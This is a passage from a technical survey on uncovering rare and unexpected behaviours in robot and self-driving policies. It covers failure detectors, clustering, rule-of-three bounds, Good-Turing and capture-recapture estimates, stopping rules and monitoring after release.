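| SAFE (without memory) | 53.7% | 46.2% | 23.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance to past failures and successes | 64.4% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| FailureSpot | 28.0% | 26.2% | 19.6% |
| STAC | 25.6% | 28.7% | 21.5% |

On new combinations, VLA-TuG barely beat the simpler version of SAFE, and every detector that did well on familiar tasks did clearly worse. Simple distance lost about two thirds of its score. Instructions had also requested these combinations, and the detectors were meant to detect failures. There is no failure to detect when a robot successfully sorts some blocks before finishing its assigned task.

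Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both false alarms and missed failures. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of the experiments where their method set a threshold, compared with at most 21% for older methods. But in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, the method set no threshold because the detector couldn't meet both limits, which is inconvenient but better than setting one that doesn't work.

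Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If a share $\rho$ of runs fail, the chance that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\rho\,\text{TPR}}{\rho\,\text{TPR}+(1-\rho)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of failures detected and FPR is the share of successful runs with a false alarm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs fail, and a detector catches 90% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate. It raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 8% are correct. That may be acceptable for choosing which recordings to review, but a robot that stopped 99 times for nothing would soon annoy its owner.

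### Rare behavior and leftover recordings

Clustering is best at finding common patterns, but a dangerous behavior may appear only once. Bauer and colleagues hide branches with less than 2% of the runs by default, to keep their diagrams readable. In a set of 60 rollouts, one run is 1.7%, so this default hides every path that only one run followed. The same default would also hide the towel on the lit burner, which happened in one run out of 100.

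Some methods lose rare behavior earlier. Averaging over a window can blur a two-second movement into the actions around it, and K-means may then put the movement in the nearest large group. *Understanding V2V Driving Scenarios through Traffic Primitives* (2018), a study of encounters between vehicles, concentrates on longer pieces of driving because very short ones give "little meaningful information". That is sensible for describing traffic, but a short piece may contain an abrupt swerve.

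A developer can fix this by reviewing the data that would otherwise be discarded: the hidden branches, DBSCAN's unassigned points, the windows farthest from their K-means centers and the runs that a language model flagged as outliers. Many will be sensor faults or dropped frames, but a person can usually recognize these quickly.

A developer can also test whether the chosen representation would reveal unexpected behavior. For example, they can add five recordings of a robot lifting paper off a bowl to thousands of ordinary runs and see where the program puts them. If it puts them in a large group called "reaching", the developer should try a shorter window, more groups or a different representation. Gupta and colleagues note that there is "no single canonical failure taxonomy" and that different methods may reveal different patterns in the same data. It therefore makes sense to group the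 runs in several ways and review any run that stands out in even one grouping.

### New does not mean harmful

In the box-closing experiment, detectors based on distance from familiar embeddings raised an alarm in every successful run with an unfamiliar box, so a developer should not treat novelty as danger. A novelty detector can also miss a dangerous behavior that has already happened several times. For example, entering a closed lane remained just as dangerous after Waymo's cars had done it repeatedly.

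Novelty is more useful for deciding what people should watch first. A reviewer can then watch the whole sequence and decide whether the behavior was helpful, pointless or dangerous. One group can contain both harmless and harmful cases, so reviewers need to watch several, including some from the edges of the group, and note the conditions that would make the behavior harmful.

### Comparing software versions

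A group that grows after a software update deserves attention even if it isn't new. *Driving Style Analysis Using Primitive Driving Patterns With Bayesian Nonparametric Approaches* (2017) did something similar with human drivers. It divided each driver's car-following into 75 patterns and compared drivers using the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of pattern $k$ for the two drivers. The same formula can compare two software versions, but the total gives little weight to rare behavior. Suppose a dangerous sequence grows from 4 to 20 in 10,000 runs. Its term in the sum is 0.002 × log 5, or about 0.003. If a harmless group grows from 30% to 35% of runs, its term is about 0.054, or 17 times as large.

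It is therefore better to compare the groups one by one. If the two versions behaved the same, at least 20 of the 24 dangerous runs would come from the new version only about once in 1,300 times. That is strong evidence of a change if the developer was already watching this group. But if the developer compares 1,000 groups, at least one is likely to grow this much by chance, so the next step is to check whether the increase continues in new recordings.

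Retraining also changes the policy embedding, which can make familiar behavior look new. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), a study of language models, avoids this problem by using a fixed network to represent behavior while the policy changes. A robot developer could run recordings from both the old and new policies through the old policy's network, but would need to keep the images as well as the embeddings.

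The situations have to be comparable too. Waymo released the software that caused its school-bus problem on August 20, around the time American schools reopen, so its cars would have passed more buses that September even if their behavior had not changed. Counting passes per stopped bus encountered would correct for this.

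## Estimating how many behaviors remain undiscovered

After sorting recorded runs into groups, a developer knows how often each kind of behavior has appeared. These counts also provide some information about behavior that hasn't appeared yet. Depending on the formula, a developer can use them to put an upper bound on how often one particular behavior occurs, estimate the chance that the next run will show something new, or estimate how many kinds are left to find. But tests of robots and cars often violate the formulas' assumptions, so the results can be badly wrong.

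### A behavior that somebody has named

Suppose a developer worries that a kitchen robot will lay a towel on a burner and later light it. If this happens with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it never happens in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The developer finds the value of $p$ at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

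Suppose a robot sets no towels on fire in 3,000 test runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/3,000, or about 0.1% per run. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 0.09%. At that rate, a fleet making 100,000 runs a day would set about 90 towels on fire each day.

If the named event is as broad as "anything a reviewer judges dangerous", the bound covers dangers that nobody listed. But if reviewers notice only half of the dangerous runs, 3,000 runs count as only 1,500 and the bound doubles to 0.2%. The bound also applies only to the mix of scenes in the test. If a towel was within reach in only 30 of the 3,000 runs, the bound for kitchens with a towel within reach is about 10%.

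ISO 21448 uses the same calculation for test drives. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, engineers choose the highest acceptable rate of harm, $A$, and the acceptable chance, $\alpha$, that a car worse than this will pass. The car must then drive a distance of $-\ln(\alpha)/A$ without any hazardous behavior. If it fails, engineers may have to modify it and start a new test. They can't extend the drive instead, because the extra chances would let too many bad cars pass. If they decide in advance to tolerate one occurrence, the test has to be about 58% longer.

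Betschinske and colleagues also describe shortening the test by multiplying how often a triggering situation occurs by the chance that the car responds hazardously. For example, if a car meets a closed lane once every 1,000 miles and handles 3,000 closures correctly, the bound is 0.1% per closure, or one entry into a closed lane per million miles. Meeting 3,000 closures on the road would take 3 million miles, but a test track or simulator can present them one after another. This works only if the artificial closures resemble real ones and somebody already knows that closures are a problem.

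### The miles needed to demonstrate safety

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) is the best-known application of this reasoning to self-driving cars. US drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal event to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The paper concludes that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

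Waymo's fleet has since driven more than 270 million driverless miles, so the distance itself is now achievable. But Waymo accumulated those miles largely by carrying passengers, and under many software versions. A contributor to the December 2025 mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pointed out that deciding whether to allow mass operation is different from asking whether a car already in mass operation has proved safe.

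In an early reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggested that crashes may be a more useful measure than deaths, because they are more common and seat belts and air bags will still protect people in driverless cars. He read Kalra and Paddock's graph as showing that a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. Thomas replied that this holds only if the cars drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

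Another reply was that nobody starts from complete ignorance. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the calculation begins with an assessor's confidence, $\theta$, that the car has already met a demanding target rate $\epsilon$. It then makes the most pessimistic assumptions that this belief allows. If no deaths occur, the miles needed for confidence $c$ that the rate is below $p$ are approximately

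$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c/(1-c)}{\theta/(1-\theta)}\right)$$

The researchers set $p$ to the human rate and $\epsilon$ a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The 90% confidence might come from a simple safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify separately. Without such a system, 90% confidence in an end-to-end policy before any driving seems hard to justify.

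### The chance that the next run shows something new

For behavior that nobody has named, the most useful number is how many kinds have appeared exactly once. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea during the Second World War, while working on the Enigma cipher. If each run belongs to one kind, and $f_1$ kinds have appeared exactly once in $n$ runs, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new kind is

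$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

In an illustrative test, 12 kinds of behavior appear exactly once in 1,000 runs, so the estimated chance that the next run shows a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The reasoning is that if one of the 1,000 runs is set aside at random, there is a 1.2% chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 999, and the next run is in much the same position as the one set aside.

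*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this chance the "missing probability mass". It is the total for all unseen kinds, so 1.2% could mean 12 kinds that each occur in 0.1% of runs, or 1,200 that each occur in 0.001%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) treats the probability of each unseen kind as a separate problem. The missing-mass estimate also doesn't measure harm. It is zero whenever $f_1$ is zero, but that doesn't prove that nothing is left to find.

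Software testers already use this estimate. In fuzzing, a computer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asked when it is safe to stop if no crash has occurred. *STADS* (2018) treats program behaviors, such as the path an input takes through the code, as species, and measures the remaining risk by the estimated chance of discovering a new one.

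Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extended the idea to include kinds with too few examples as well as those with none. They applied it to data from wearable motion sensors and to 275 hospital admissions. With finely divided categories, kinds with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the probability in both datasets. They take the similar results as a sign that the method is general, but 275 admissions spread over detailed diagnosis codes would leave few examples per code in any case.

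No one seems to have published a use of Good-Turing on a robot policy. A developer who groups randomly chosen runs by behavior already has the necessary data, and could use Bauer and colleagues' behavior graphs to do the grouping.

### Koopman's heavy tail

A long test can find many surprises without making the next one much less likely. In a 2018 NASA talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Philip Koopman illustrated this by comparing two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The last row of the table adds the number used in the Good-Turing estimate.

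| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |
| Kinds expected to appear exactly once | 0.05 | 990 |

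Both tests record about 1,000 surprises in total, but the number of kinds seen exactly once shows which world the car is in. In the second world, 990 such kinds in a billion miles imply a new kind of surprise about once every million miles, about as often as at the start. A developer can therefore check for a heavy tail, meaning a large share of risk spread over very many rare events, instead of assuming one.

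The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. A policy that learns to stay out of one closed lane may also stay out of many others, and driving and fixing would then work better than the example suggests. Koopman's own slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". But fixes can also fail, as when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after an update.

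Koopman returned to the argument in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), where he stresses new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may want to cross, but a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is a road worker, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. A policy may have been trained on many examples of people, poles and stop signs and still confuse these two situations. Koopman also speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior harder to train away.

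He accepts that remote workers can help cars handle surprises, but only if the car recognizes that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes a related point about ISO 21448. If the tail is heavy, finding enough unknown hazards to be highly confident before release may cost too much, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

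### Comparing what two searches found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have used the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults a large program contains. With two search methods in place of two catches, the estimated total is

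$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of behaviors each method found and $m$ is the number both found. Suppose, for illustration, that a simulation search finds 30 behaviors and a review of field logs finds 20, with 6 in common. The simulation search found 6 of the 20 in the logs, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all behaviors, there are 30/0.3 = 100 in total. The two methods together have found 44, so about 56 remain.

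A common correction for small samples, Chapman's formula, gives

$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1=\frac{31\times 21}{7}-1=92$$

Both formulas assume that every behavior is equally easy to find, or at least that behaviors that are easy for one method to find aren't especially easy for the other. Suppose there are 220 behaviors. Twenty are easy, and each method has a 50% chance of finding each one. The other 200 are hard, and the simulation search has a 10% chance of finding each one, while the log review has a 5% chance. On average, the simulation search finds 10 + 20 = 30, the log review finds 10 + 10 = 20, and they share 5 + 1 = 6. These are the same numbers as in the first example, so the estimate is again about 100, less than half the true total. The estimate is too low because five of the six shared behaviors are easy ones, so the overlap makes the search look more complete than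 it is.

Some behaviors may be impossible for either method to find. If both searches detect only collisions, neither will report a robot that tidies a shelf, and no formula can infer that behavior from their results.

Mistakes in matching can instead make the estimate too high. If one reviewer writes "sorting" and another writes "tidying" for the same behavior, the overlap may fall from 6 to 4, which raises the estimate from 100 to 150. The estimate is also too high when methods specialize in different places, such as kitchens and garages, because they find few of the same behaviors.

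Capture-recapture has a long history in software inspection, where each inspector counts as one catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), an early application covered 13 review sessions, but the estimates could not be checked at the time because nobody knew the true number of defects. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) estimated how many software agents' actions were missing from all three incomplete logs and compared the estimates with the true count. When he made losses a fifth more likely for actions that one of the logs could never show, the 95% intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time. The intervals were barely wider than before, so the problem could not be detected from the output.

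### Deliberately difficult runs

The rule of three and Good-Turing both require a random sample. Adversarial searches such as RedVLA choose scenes because they cause trouble, so neither formula applies to their results. Passing such a search is also limited evidence if developers keep fixing the policy until it passes. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the "pesticide paradox", in which the remaining bugs are the ones the tests can't find.

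If a tester knows how much more often a scene occurs in the test than in reality, importance sampling can correct the rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $I_i$ is 1 if the behavior occurred in run $i$ and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is the real-world probability of the scene, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test. Suppose a wet plate lies next to a cloth in 1% of real runs but in half of 1,000 test runs. The robot stops to wipe in 50 of those 500 runs and in none of the other 500. The uncorrected rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. Each wiping run gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the corrected rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%.

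*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to evaluate a driving system 2 to 20 times faster than plain random sampling. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) combines it with a search for new types of failure in the same set of runs. But the weights are only as accurate as the tester's knowledge of how often scenes occur in reality, and they can't correct for scenes that the test never includes.

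### What counts as a kind

The Good-Turing estimate can depend heavily on how behaviors are grouped. In the invented example where a robot lit a burner under a towel in one of 100 runs, grouping by whole sequence leaves one kind that appeared only once, so the estimate is 1%. Grouping by single actions leaves no kind that appeared only once, so the estimate is zero.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, measured this effect on recordings from German highways. They calculated how many recorded scenarios it would take to be 95% sure of seeing every known category at least once, along with one new category that makes up 0.1% of traffic. It would take 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories and 35,773 with 253. Their training set had 9,841 scenarios, which would be more than enough with 64 categories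 but far too few with 253.

The difference comes from known categories that are even rarer than the imagined new one. When Roßberg and colleagues lowered the new category's frequency to 0.001%, it became the hardest to find, and all the answers were close to 300,000, as the rule of three predicts. A developer should therefore settle on the grouping before looking at the results and report the estimate for several levels of detail.

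### New software and new places

Each of these estimates applies only to one policy in one set of conditions. Strictly speaking, a retrained policy is a new system with no runs of its own. Discarding the earlier evidence seems wasteful, but using it requires a reason to believe that the update did no harm.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how this belief affects the amount of testing a new version needs. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor now has only a vague belief that the new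 version is no worse, rather than strong confidence that it meets the target.

The same calculation applies to a move from one city to another. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo was serving 10 US cities by early 2026 and planned to add others, including London. A low rate of new behavior in Phoenix is weak evidence of a low rate in London, where cars drive on the left.

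### A defensible stopping rule

Testing has to stop at some point, and a developer should write down when before it starts. ISO 21448 requires the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario to be "sufficiently small", but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk without setting numbers. An illustrative rule for a kitchen robot might look like this:

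| Part of the rule | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| System and conditions | One fixed software version, doing 40 listed tasks in kitchens chosen at random from the intended market |
| Sample | 6,000 independent runs, kept separate from adversarial tests |
| Detection | Reviewers must notice at least 90% of behaviors that the developer has planted in the recordings |
| Dangerous behavior | None, which gives a bound of 3/5,400, or about 0.06% per run |
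| New kinds | At most 12 that appear exactly once, an estimated 0.2% chance per run |
| Restart | Any retraining, new task or new type of home |

The acceptable rates should depend on the harm. A bound of 0.06% may be fine for spilled water but is far too high for fires, which need much longer tests or a separate safeguard, such as a burner that the robot can't operate. The limit on new kinds of behavior is useful even if every kind found so far was harmless, because the same behavior may be dangerous in another scene. If the estimated chance of finding something new doesn't fall as testing continues, the undiscovered behaviors may form a heavy tail of the kind Koopman describes, and the developer should invest in ways for the robot to stop safely or ask for help.

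An average rate isn't enough either. Koopman and Widen argue that a self-driving car should also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would be negligent for a human. A rule for cars could therefore set separate limits for school buses, road workers and pedestrians.

### Checking the estimate after release

A developer can start with a small fleet, which limits the harm if the first estimate was wrong, and expand it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on this practice, which is called "confidence bootstrapping".

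Suppose 100 robots each make 20 runs a day. If no dangerous behavior is detected in 30 days, the fleet has made 60,000 runs and the bound falls to 0.005%. But if triggers and reviewers would catch only one dangerous run in ten, those runs count as only 6,000, and the bound is 0.05%.

Field data can also show that the release decision was wrong. If the developer claimed at most one dangerous run in 100,000 and the fleet has four in its first 100,000 runs, the chance of four or more at the claimed rate is only about 2%. ISO 21448 includes this kind of check by requiring manufacturers to monitor whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the standard may also require a new evaluation when somebody discovers a new hazard or traffic rules change. For severe harm, the rule should require the developer to restrict the fleet after one event,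 without waiting for a statistically convincing number of events.

The logs need enough detail to support these decisions. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by stopping a car unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, even an assessor trying to be cautious may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A robot's log should at least separate unnecessary stops, harmless surprises and dangerous surprises, and record the software version for each.
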